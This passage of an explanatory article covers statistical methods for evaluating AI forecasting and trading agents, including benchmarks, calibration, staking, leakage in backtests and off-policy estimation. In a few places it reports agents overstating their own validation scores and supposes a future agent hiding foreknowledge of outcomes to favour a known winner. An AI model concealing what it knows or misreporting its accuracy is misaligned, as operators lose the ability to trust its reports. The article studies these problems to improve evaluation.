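Claude and GPT-5.2 had better resolution than the market but worse calibration. Gemini's small advantage came mainly from calibration. These differences are probably too small to interpret. The share of events that happen in each group varies by chance, so with 350 forecasts in ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have a calibration error of about 0.005, close to Gemini's 0.0051.

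The results by topic need similar caution. Claude's edge in the 12 cryptocurrency rounds was +0.0148, the highest of 30 combinations of model and topic, while no model had a positive edge in the six geopolitics rounds. On 84 questions, Claude's edge is only about two standard errors from zero, and the highest of 30 results could be this large by chance. *Foresight Arena* suggests that late forecasts let the models use cryptocurrency news before prices had fully absorbed it, which is plausible.

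### How many forecasts it takes

For a one-sided test at 5% significance with 80% power, the number of forecasts needed is

*2.487² × 4 × q × (1 − q) × (b − p)² / edge²*

*Foresight Arena* assumes that events have near-even odds and that the agent's forecast typically differs from the market's by 15 percentage points. Under these assumptions, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, which is how many the benchmark collected. Detecting an edge of 0.01 takes four times as many.

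This calculation treats the edge and the size of the disagreement as separate quantities. They are separate for an agent that is partly wrong. But if an agent is perfectly calibrated, including on the questions where it disagrees with the market, its edge is the squared disagreement. Putting that into the formula cancels one power of the edge, and near even odds the number of forecasts becomes

*2.487² / edge ≈ 6.2 / edge*

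| Brier edge | Forecasts needed if the disagreement is 15 points | Disagreement of a perfectly calibrated agent | Forecasts needed for that agent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 56 | 22 points | 124 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 14 points | 310 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 10 points | 620 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 7 points | 1,240 |

The two assumptions agree near an edge of 0.02 and differ by a factor of more than four at 0.005. (In the first row, an agent that disagrees by only 15 points would have to be underconfident, because a perfectly calibrated one would have an edge of 0.15², or about 0.02.)

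The benchmark's results suggest that confirming an edge could take fewer forecasts than the 2,200 to 15,500 quoted earlier. That range assumed a 15-point difference from the market, but the standard errors imply that Claude's forecasts differed by roughly seven points. An agent that was always right when it disagreed by seven points would have an expected edge of 0.0049, which is the same as Claude's score. Confirming an edge of that size would take about 1,200 forecasts, or less than a year at the expected rate of 200 rounds a year.

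GLM-4.7 also differed from the market by about seven points, but unlike the other model, it doesn't seem to have gained from this. *Foresight Arena* describes it as following the market with added noise, and random differences of seven points would worsen its score by about 0.07², or 0.005, on average.

An evaluator might score only the questions where the agent clearly disagrees with the market. If the agent is right, its expected edge grows with the square of the disagreement while the noise grows only in proportion to it, so bolder forecasts are more informative even though they are noisier. *Foresight Arena* proposes this restriction for a different reason, that bolder forecasts shrink the standard error, but the variance formula implies the opposite.

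### World Cup matches against closing odds

Closing odds can serve as the reference forecast too. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven language models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 men's football World Cup. A match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win after 90 minutes, so the Brier score adds up the squared errors for the three outcomes. It runs from 0 to 2, and a forecast that gives each outcome a probability of one third scores 0.667. These scores aren't comparable with those for yes/no questions.

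Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, forecasting two hours before kick-off with web search, scored 0.497, and the closing odds scored 0.498 after removal of the bookmakers' margin. Gemini was the best of the seven models, so the comparison is biased in its favor. The sample of 104 matches is also far too small to interpret a gap of 0.001. If Gemini's probabilities typically differed from the odds by five percentage points, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.008.

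The models' forecasts were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.943. None of the 21 pairwise comparisons between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

The same 104 matches were enough to detect the effect of web search. A day before kick-off, the models scored 0.512 on average with search and 0.535 without it, an improvement with a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.040. This interval is far narrower than the one for Gemini's average, 0.433 to 0.587, because it comes from comparing forecasts of the same match with and without search.

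Search complicates the comparison with bookmakers, however, because a model can find the odds and repeat them. With search, the models' written explanations mentioned markets or odds 60 percentage points more often than without it. A model that repeats the odds will score about as well as the bookmakers even if it could not forecast the matches on its own. To find out whether a model adds any information to the odds, the evaluator needs to examine the matches where its forecasts differ from them.

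### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

A group of skilled people can provide the reference where no liquid market exists. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a tournament series called FutureEval that compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes/no question, the bot team's score is

*100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)*

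A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. This logarithmic score is proper, like the Brier score, but penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---:|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
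| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals were still ahead by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. The choice of bots made a much larger difference, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

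### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that the test was too noisy to separate them, so the confidence interval is more informative. With a p-value of 0.935, the 0.26-point gap is only about 0.08 standard errors from zero, which makes the standard error about 3.2 points. The 95% interval runs from a lead of about 6 points for the bots to a lead of about 6.5 points for the professionals.

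A six-point lead is roughly the difference between assigning 53% and 50% to the outcome that occurred. An operator might well care about a difference that size, and the summer tournament's results are consistent with either side having such a lead. They do rule out a gap like the 20 points of mid-2025, at least on questions of this kind. The evidence that the bots have improved is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they have caught up.

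To show equality, an evaluator has to choose the largest gap that wouldn't matter and then show that the true gap is smaller. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against each end of the range from minus that gap to plus that gap. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the range. For the summer tournament, the 90% interval extends to about 5.5 points, so the teams count as equivalent only if the evaluator chose a larger gap than that. Showing that two truly equal teams were within two points of each other, with 80% power, would take about 22 times as many questions.

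### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so they and the newest systems have answered different questions. The benchmark therefore adjusts each score for the question's difficulty, which it estimates from other forecasts of the same question.

The adjustment needs some link between the old questions and the new, such as a model that has forecast both sets. Suppose superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an older model averaged 0.15. On the 2026 questions, the older model averages 0.18 and a new model averages 0.13. If the older model forecasts as well as it did in 2024, the new questions are harder by 0.03. The new model's adjusted score is then 0.13 − 0.03 = 0.10, the same as the superforecasters' score.

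The weak point is the assumption that the older model forecasts as well as it did. The gap between its training data and the events has grown by two years. If this alone worsened its score by 0.02, the questions became harder by only 0.01, and the new model's adjusted score would be 0.12. A single difficulty figure also can't show that a question is hard for machines but easy for people.

In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters. Two xAI systems had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters'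 median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

"Parity" here means only that the tests found no significant difference. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, interprets it the same way in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until new human forecasts are available, the p-values probably understate the uncertainty, because they can't fully reflect an error in the link between the two sets of questions.

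Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes what the questions measure. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. One question from the prediction platforms was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a system can largely answer from climate data. Good Judgment also argues that nobody has established whether the leading systems forecast independently or combine existing market prices.

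An evaluator can test the second objection by subtracting the market's score from the system's on the same questions. A system that copies market prices could match or beat a group of superforecasters, but the difference between its Brier score and the market's would be zero.

### Accuracy and profit

Evaluators disagree about whether forecasting agents should be judged by accuracy or by profit. *Foresight Arena* argues for accuracy, because profit also depends on how much the agent stakes and when it buys and sells. In Prediction Arena, for instance, the same six models lost far more on Kalshi than on Polymarket.

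Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, treats profit as a natural sign that AI has become good at forecasting. One founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Both figures come from the founders themselves, and people whose agents lost money have less reason to talk about it. Still, a long, audited record of profits would be hard to dismiss, because market prices are hard to beat and traders have to back their forecasts with money.

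An agent can profit from trading against a market even when its expected Brier score is worse than the market's. Suppose a contract costs $0.50, the agent forecasts 60% and the true probability is 54%. The agent is off by six points and the market by four, so the agent's expected Brier edge is 0.04² − 0.06², or −0.002. But buying the contract still makes four cents on average, because it is worth $0.54. A fixed stake is profitable on average if the forecast and the true probability are on the same side of the price, while beating the market's Brier score also requires the forecast to be closer to the true probability than the price is.

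In *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, Hubáček and Šír (2020) develop this into a trading method. A bookmaker or market maker has to quote prices on everything, while a trader can choose which to accept. Hubáček and Šír prove that a trader can make systematic profits with a less accurate model if its errors differ enough from the market's. They therefore recommend training the model to make its errors less correlated with the market's, instead of only for accuracy. Their calculations mostly leave out the gap between buying and selling prices, which a real trader has to pay.

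A simple staking rule makes the relation exact. If the agent buys 2 × (*p* − *b*) contracts at the market price, or bets the same amount against the event when *p* is below *b*, then before costs

*profit = Brier edge + (p − b)²*

In the example, the agent buys a fifth of a contract, so its expected profit is 0.2 × $0.04 = $0.008. This equals its Brier edge (−0.002) plus its squared disagreement with the market (0.01). For a given level of accuracy, an agent that disagrees more with the market makes more money on average.

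The formula also shows why accuracy takes longer to measure than profit. The contract agent says 52% when the market says 50%, so its Brier edge is 0.02², or 0.0004. Detecting that edge takes 6.2 / 0.0004, or about 15,500 forecasts, four times the 3,850 contracts needed to detect its profit. Under the staking rule, the agent's expected profit is twice its Brier edge with the same noise, so detecting the profit takes a quarter of the sample.

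The same reasoning gives a more favourable view of Claude's results in *Foresight Arena*. If its forecasts differed from the market's by seven percentage points, the staking rule would have earned about $0.01 per forecast (0.0049 + 0.0049). That is nearly three standard errors above zero, although the accuracy advantage was not significant. The estimate is rough, is for the best of five models, and assumes that the agent could trade at the midpoint for free.

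### When profit and accuracy coincide

Under one staking rule, accuracy and profit become the same thing. An agent that follows the Kelly criterion, using its own probability *p*, stakes (*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) of its wealth on a contract priced at *b*. A win multiplies its wealth by *p* / *b*, and a loss multiplies it by (1 − *p*) / (1 − *b*). Its expected log growth per bet is therefore

*q × ln(p / b) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − b))*

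The long-run growth rate of a Kelly bettor's wealth equals the bettor's expected advantage over the market on the logarithmic score, so its wealth grows in the long run only if its forecasts beat the market's on that score. FutureEval's score has the same form but uses the professionals' forecast instead of the market price.

The agent that says 60% when the true probability is 54% fails this test. At a price of $0.50, it stakes the full Kelly amount, 20% of its wealth, on each bet, and its expected log growth is −0.0042 per bet. After 500 bets, it would typically have about 12% of its starting wealth. If it staked half the Kelly amount, its expected log growth would be +0.0030 per bet, and it would typically end with about four and a half times its starting wealth. The forecasts are the same, so you can't tell from the return alone whether an agent forecasts badly or stakes too much.

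Turning $35 into $2 million, as claimed, takes a total log growth of about 11. By the same formula, the contract agent's log growth at full Kelly stakes is 0.0008 per bet, so it would need nearly 14,000 bets, or about 65 a day for seven months, each settled before the next begins. The founder's agent must have had a much larger edge, faster markets or a lot of luck.

The formula applies only if the agent stakes the full Kelly amount, reinvests its winnings, and trades at the quoted price without paying fees or moving the market. Each bet also has to settle before the agent makes the next one. The contract agent doesn't meet this last condition because it usually has about 900 contracts open and can't reinvest the money until they settle.

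## Scoring before the outcomes are known

Scoring only the cases that have resolved can reverse the ranking of two agents, because cases that resolve early often differ from the rest.

Suppose two agents forecast the same 100 questions of the form "Will X happen this year?", and 30 of the events happen, spread evenly through the year. A question resolves to yes as soon as its event happens, but it can't resolve to no until the year ends. At mid-year, 15 questions have resolved, all to yes.

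| Agent | Brier score at mid-year, 15 questions | Brier score at year's end, 100 questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always says 90% | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Always says 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |

In June, the agent that always says 90% looks almost perfect. By December, its score is much worse than the other agent's, and worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always saying 50%. Asking more questions wouldn't have fixed the June score, because every question resolved by then would still have been a yes.

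The contract agent's settled contracts are safe to score because each one settles after 90 days, whether it wins or loses. Suppose instead that winning contracts paid out as soon as the event happened, with the events spread evenly over the 90 days, while losing ones still took the full 90. On day 100, the agent's settled contracts would show an average profit of about 36 cents, although its true average is two cents. An agent with no skill would show about 34 cents, although its true average is zero.

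### Cohorts and censored cases

The simplest remedy is to group cases that began at about the same time into a cohort and score them once they have all reached the same age. On day 100, the evaluator would score every contract bought in the first ten days and none of the later ones, even those that had already paid out. The score is then unbiased, but it measures the agent as it was three months earlier.

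The evaluator can get an earlier answer by using a shorter age and changing the question to match. Each agent could also state the chance that X happens by the end of June. All 100 of these questions resolve on 30 June, 15 to yes and 85 to no. If the agents spread their probabilities evenly over the year, they forecast 45% and 15% and score 0.22 and 0.13. The better forecaster now gets the better score, six months early. This works only if skill at the shorter range carries over to the longer one.

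When cases begin at different times, the evaluator can treat the open ones as censored. A censored case isn't a no. It shows only that the event hadn't happened by the case's current age. Statisticians combine such cases in a survival curve, which gives the share of cases still open at each age. The standard estimate, by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, multiplies one factor per period:

*share still open = product of (1 − events in the period / cases under observation at its start)*

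Suppose 200 one-year questions open in January and another 200 in April. By the end of June, 15 events in each group have happened within three months of opening, and 15 more in the January group have happened in the following three months. The estimated chance that an event doesn't happen in its first three months is 1 − 30/400, or 92.5%. For the next three months, the calculation uses only the 185 January questions that were still open, which gives 1 − 15/185, or 91.9%. The product is 85%, so an event has an estimated 15% chance of happening within six months. Dividing all 45 events by all 400 questions would give only 11%, because half of the questions have been open for just three months.

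The estimate assumes that the reason for censoring is unrelated to the outcome. That is reasonable here, since the opening date is the only reason. The assumption would fail if the April questions were about less likely events, or if people stopped following questions that were going badly.

### Delayed labels for a live agent

Ren and Ahn point out that users often leave without complaint when an agent fails them, so an evaluator who counted silence as satisfaction would overrate the agent. For their business-analysis agent, they used three labels that become available after a session ends: whether the user returns, how long that takes, and whether the next request is a "redo", meaning that its wording largely repeats the last one. If the user doesn't return within the chosen period, the session is censored and doesn't count as a success.

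In 63% of sessions the user sent only one message, so the conversation gave little sign of whether the answer had helped. These labels supplied much of the missing information, because users later returned after 71.5% of the single-message sessions. The other 28.5% were censored.

The return rate alone was misleading. Users came back within seven days after 79.1% of failed sessions and only 60.4% of the others, but many were trying the same task again. After a failure, the median gap before the next session was nine minutes, and 38.6% of the next sessions were redos, compared with 6.4% after a success. When Ren and Ahn left out the redos, the return rates became 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% otherwise, with overlapping confidence intervals. Scoring by the corrected rate would no longer reward failure, but this evidence doesn't clearly show that the rate can identify failed sessions.

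They turned the episode into a general test, under which a measure is unfit for use if it improves when the agent's work gets worse. An evaluator can run this test on old logs before trusting any early measure.

### Surrogates

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome, such as a return visit or the market price a week after a purchase. The simplest version in business multiplies the short-run effect on a metric by a conversion factor. Participants in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, call this an "autosurrogate". An example would be first-month revenue multiplied by twelve.

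*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful method that can combine several early measurements. It can apply to a decision that has no market price, such as an agent's proposal to raise a subscription from $20 to $25 a month. In this example, the outcome is how many months a customer stays in the first year.

1. Offer the new price to a random half of new customers and the old price to the rest. After a month, record the surrogate, here whether the customer used the service on at least ten days. Suppose 50% did at $20 and 40% did at $25.
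2. Take earlier customers whose first year is complete, and work out how the surrogate predicts the outcome. Suppose frequent users stayed nine months on average and the others four.
3. Use this relationship to predict the stay of every customer in the experiment. The prediction is the surrogate index. It averages 6.5 months at $20 and 6 months at $25.
4. Subtract one average from the other. The higher price shortens the predicted stay by half a month.

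Predicted revenue is 6.5 × $20, or $130, at the old price and 6 × $25, or $150, at the new one. After one month instead of twelve, the evaluator can see that the agent's proposal looks good. With several surrogates, step 2 becomes a regression of the outcome on all of them.

The method needs three assumptions. Customers offered the two prices must not differ systematically, which random assignment ensures. Early behaviour must predict how long customers stay in the same way for earlier customers as for current ones. Finally, the action must affect the outcome only through the surrogates, so that once the evaluator knows how much a customer used the service, knowing the price would not help predict how long the customer will stay.

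The last assumption, called surrogacy, is doubtful in this example. Some customers may use the service as much as ever while they look for a cheaper one. If frequent users stay only seven months at $25 and the others stay three, the true average stay is 4.6 months and the revenue is $115. The price rise then loses $15 per customer, although the index predicted a gain of $20. A larger experiment would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

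Athey and colleagues suggest that smaller classes may raise pupils' later earnings by improving social and other skills that test scores don't fully capture, so an index built from test scores would miss part of the benefit. They also show that the evaluator can't detect this failure from the two datasets alone, because neither contains the action, the surrogates and the final outcome for the same people.

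A surrogate can move in the opposite direction from the final outcome even when the whole effect on that outcome passes through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that makes loyal users much more active and wavering users slightly less active. Average activity rises, but overall retention can fall because the wavering users are the ones likely to cancel.

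Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predict later employment. Six quarters of data gave an estimate close to the nine-year effect, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the actual outcomes. The standard errors are smaller because the prediction leaves out unrelated later events, the same reason that the reference gap is less noisy than profit.

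*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found something similar in a business. Effects estimated with a surrogate index after the first month of data were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months, without converting it into a long-term prediction, did no detectable good, so the conversion in step 2 can matter a great deal.

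These successes come from cases where researchers could check the answer, and they may not carry over to a new kind of action. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, argue that strong surrogate conditions "almost always fail in practice". They treat the late outcomes as missing data. The evaluator collects the real outcome for some of the cases and uses the surrogates to make the estimate more precise, without assuming that the surrogates account for the whole effect. For the subscription, that means following some customers at each price for the full year.

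*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) takes a more favourable view, based on experiments at Netflix. It acknowledges that novelty, fatigue and clickbait can make short-term effects differ from long-term ones, but concludes that the benefit of running more and faster tests probably outweighs the loss of reliability. This is persuasive for a company that makes hundreds of small, reversible changes, but less so for an agent making a single large decision it can't undo.

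### Predicting how an unfinished run will end

Waiting for software agents to produce a result costs money, even though it doesn't take a year. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified costs between $715 and $935 for three recent models. In one of the paper's examples, an agent made its only change to the source code at step 23. The change was correct, but the agent spent another 22 steps testing.

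EarlyEval stops such runs early and records a predicted result. Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 past runs with known results and cut each one off at every step. They used these partial runs to train two predictors made of decision trees, one for success and one for failure. The predictors use features such as the number of edits, repeated actions, error messages and, where a benchmark publishes its solutions, the overlap with the correct answer. When a new agent runs, both predictors update after every step, and EarlyEval ends the run if either probability passes a threshold.

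To test the method on unfamiliar agents, Shi and colleagues left out each agent in turn, trained on the rest and predicted the results of the one left out. On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 95%, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs and predicted 95% of those correctly. This saved 26% of all steps and changed each agent's success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. The ranking of the 16 agents hardly changed. Lowering the threshold to 75% saved 63% of steps but changed the success rates by 4.1 points.

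An error of 1.1 points is small when agents are ten points apart, but a developer looking for a two-point improvement would do better to finish the runs.

The failure predictor was more reliable than the success predictor. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, 96.6% of the failure predictor's predictions were right at the chosen threshold, while the success predictor's confidence never got high enough to stop a run. On TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, the success predictor was right only 69% of the time when the agent's scaffold was unfamiliar. Shi and colleagues therefore used only the failure predictor to rank agents on these two benchmarks.

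Ending runs early only when they are predicted to fail biases scores downward, because a mistaken prediction can lower an agent's score but never raise it. In one of the TerminalBench tests, scores fell by 2.0 points on average, and one agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6. Agents that struggle for a long time and then recover probably lose the most, so a developer who has just taught an agent to recover from errors might not see the improvement.

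EarlyEval works because the agent's own steps largely determine the result, but what the contract agent does on the day it buys can't determine the outcome of an election three months later.

### Replaying past events

Another way to avoid the wait is to test an agent on events that have already happened, which traders call backtesting. The evaluator picks a past date, shows the agent only the information available then, and scores its actions against the known outcomes.

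*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) rebuilds past Kalshi markets from records of the order book (the list of offers to buy and sell), completed trades, and each contract's closing and settlement. It puts these records on a single timeline and groups them by event. A simulator replays them in order and calls the agent at fixed intervals, every five minutes in the paper's experiments. An order that accepts an existing offer trades immediately at the recorded price. An order that waits at its own price joins a queue behind the offers already there, and the simulator uses the recorded trades to decide when it fills.

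The simulator also charges a fee of 1.75 cents for accepting an offer on a $0.50 contract, which would reduce the contract agent's edge from two cents to a quarter of a cent. Confirming the smaller edge from profits would take about 246,000 contracts instead of 3,850. The fee is only 0.44 cents for an order that waits in the queue, but that order may never trade.

The first release has four events from January 2026, with about 379,000 snapshots of the order book and 297,000 trades. Each agent started every event with $1,000. An agent based on GPT-4.1 nano lost $110.62 in total, one that traded at random lost $5.13, and a simple rule that buys after unusual price falls made $66.68. The rule made $64.10 of that in one Bitcoin market, so its profit is weak evidence of skill.

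A replay can't show how other traders would have responded to the agent. If the agent buys every cheap contract on offer, the recorded traders' later orders stay the same. Arora and Malpani also leave out delays in placing orders, and they warn that repeated tuning on four events will produce strategies that suit only those four. The replay is still a good test of whether an agent understands fees, places valid orders and limits its stakes.

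### How the future leaks into a replay

A replay is a fair test of foresight only if there is no leakage, meaning that no information from after the decision date reaches the agent. GPT-4.1 nano was trained well before January 2026, but a newer model's training data may include the results of the football games.

Grady and colleagues saw this in *KellyBench*, their football-betting test. Before betting on Burnley's match against Manchester City, a GPT-5.4 agent wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 0–3, but it followed its statistical model, as its instructions required. A future agent might be less open about what it knows and choose a model that favours the known winner. An agent that remembered only that the season was unusually high-scoring could also benefit, by lowering its estimates for draws without saying so.

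Leakage is unlikely to have changed the main finding of *KellyBench*, because every model lost money on average and foreknowledge should raise returns. A profit would have been much harder to interpret, since leakage could have contributed to it.

Two studies by Wang measured how much models remember about stocks. In one, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The other, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), gave the same model only a company's ticker and the dates of an earnings announcement. The model correctly predicted the direction of the share price 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training cutoff, but only 53.3% of the time for later ones. A trading agent based on Gemini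 gained 0.326% per announcement before its cutoff when it could see the company's name, and lost 0.255% after it.

Search tools can also reveal outcomes to the agent, even when results are restricted by date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. One result was labeled with a January date but highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October. Such leaks happen because site owners update old pages without changing the date, and because sidebars show current news.

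Removing such pages doesn't entirely solve the problem, because today's search engine still ranks the remaining ones. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions each, and recommends using stronger safeguards or searching a frozen copy of the web with reliable dates.

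Dating information even a few hours too early can make a losing trading rule look profitable. Using 2026 data, Wang tested a rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When the test treated each headline as available from the start of its calendar day, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When the test treated headlines as available only from the minute of publication, and traded at the next market opening, the rule lost 0.067%. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the market had closed, which the first version had traded on at a closing price set before they appeared.

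The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 tests a forecaster on the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was no. This is the mid-year error again, because the evaluator has kept only the questions that resolved early. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another.

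### Random validation days

Agents that build their own prediction models can also leak future data to themselves. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, agents predicted how futures contracts would rank by their return over the next 20 trading days. Each agent held back some of its training data to estimate how well its model would perform. The researchers scored the model on later data the agent had never seen. The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one.

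Some agents chose their validation days at random. The 20-day returns from two neighbouring days have 19 days in common, so training on Monday and Wednesday gives a model most of the answer for Tuesday. Of the 28 runs that did this, 26 reported a score more than 0.2 above the real one. Real scores were typically about 0.1, so these reported scores were roughly three or more times the real ones. Among 115 runs that validated on a later period instead, the median difference between the reported and real scores was −0.009.

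The remedy is to validate on a later period, after a gap at least as long as the outcome takes to resolve. Among agents instructed to leave such a gap, none overstated its score by more than 0.049. The researchers left 41 trading days between the training data and the first period they scored. A model that predicts the contract agent's payouts would need a 90-day gap.

Grady and colleagues found similar mistakes in *KellyBench*, where results had leaked into the agent's backtest or predictions in seven of the 25 runs. An operator should therefore check an agent's report of its own accuracy, even if the agent isn't trying to mislead anyone.

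### Testing for leakage

The usual test for leakage checks whether a model scores worse on events after its training cutoff than on events before it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this test is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, with gaps in Brier score of up to 0.061. A model legitimately knows more about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones, so its accuracy falls with time even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie also prove that adding more questions cannot distinguish this decline from one caused by leakage. A steady score does not rule out leakage either.

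One way to separate a model's legitimate knowledge from its memory of outcomes is to compare its error on questions resolved just before and just after its training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there suggests leakage. The jump measures only leakage near the cutoff, and it is smaller if news takes months to enter the training data or if the outcomes were nearly certain beforehand.

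Another way to estimate leakage is to compare the tested model with an older one that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.14 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the older model's worsens from 0.18 to 0.21 on the same questions. The older model's change of 0.03 reflects the fading of legitimate knowledge and any difference in difficulty between the earlier and later questions. The remaining 0.03 of the tested model's 0.06 change is the estimated leakage, so its adjusted score before the cutoff is 0.17. This assumes that both models' legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate. If the older model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the method overstates the leakage.

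With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found a sign of leakage at the cutoff of one current model and no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs of five others. All five had scored better on the older questions, so leakage may be less common than the simple comparison suggests, though the tests could miss small effects.

Small amounts can matter, however. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the true outcome, the Brier score falls by the fraction

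*w × (2 − w)*

An honest forecast of 60% for an event that happens has a squared error of 0.16. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the error falls by 75%, to 0.04.

Wang's benchmark also tests for leakage by running each market period twice, once with real names and once with invented names, no dates and rescaled prices. A better result with the real names suggests that the model is using what it learned about the companies in training. Disguising the data makes recognition less likely but can't rule it out, because a model might still identify the 2020 crash from the shape of the prices.

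The other check covers the replay software. Wang replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and reruns the agent's recorded decisions. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, later data must have leaked into it. The check caught all 48 planted leaks when the chosen days were decision days, but it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data when the days were at fixed points in the period. It also can't detect what a model remembers from training, so an evaluator needs both kinds of test.

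The safest course is to use only events that resolve after the model's release, because developers' stated cutoffs are approximate. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November when told that its cutoff was in November. The model may have guessed, because newspapers had discussed a visit in October. Using the release date removes doubt about whether the model saw the outcomes in training, but the evaluator has to wait for outcomes again.

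### Estimating a new agent's value from an old agent's logs

An operator who wants to replace one agent with another already has a record of real decisions and real outcomes. The old agent made those decisions, but the operator can reweight them to resemble the new agent's choices. This is called importance weighting:

*estimated value = average of (new agent's probability of the action / old agent's probability of the action) × result*

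Suppose that each time the contract agent buys, it chooses between a weather contract and a politics contract, both at $0.50. Weather contracts make one cent on average and politics contracts make six. The old agent picks weather 80% of the time, which gives its usual average of two cents. The new agent would pick weather only 40% of the time. A log of 1,000 settled contracts might look like this:

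| Contract | Old agent | New agent | Weight | Purchases in log | Total profit | Weighted profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weather | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 800 | $8 | $4 |
| Politics | 20% | 60% | 3 | 200 | $12 | $36 |

The weighted profits add up to $40, or four cents per contract, so the new agent should earn twice as much as the old one. The evaluator learns this without the new agent buying anything. With only two fixed probabilities, averaging the profits for each type of contract separately would give the same answer. The weights become useful when the agents' probabilities change from case to case, because each logged decision can have its own weight.

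The estimate is noisier than an ordinary average because a few purchases count three times. The 1,000 contracts give only about as much precision as 500 equally weighted ones, and the standard error is 2.2 cents, more than half of the estimate. Using each contract's price after seven days instead of its payout would reduce the standard error to about 0.3 cents, if the gaps for each type of contract have a standard deviation of five cents.

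The method also requires overlap, meaning that the old agent must sometimes have taken each action the new agent might take. If the old agent had bought politics contracts only 1% of the time, each of those purchases would have a weight of 60, and 1,000 logged purchases would provide about as much information as 28 purchases by the new agent. If it had never bought them, the log would contain nothing about 60% of the new agent's purchases. The formula would still give an estimate, 0.4 cents, but it would be wrong. An evaluator could detect the problem from the weights, which would average 0.4 instead of about 1.

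Long tasks make the problem much worse because the weights multiply. If a run consists of ten such choices, each with the original 80% and 20%, then 1,000 logged runs give about as much information as one.

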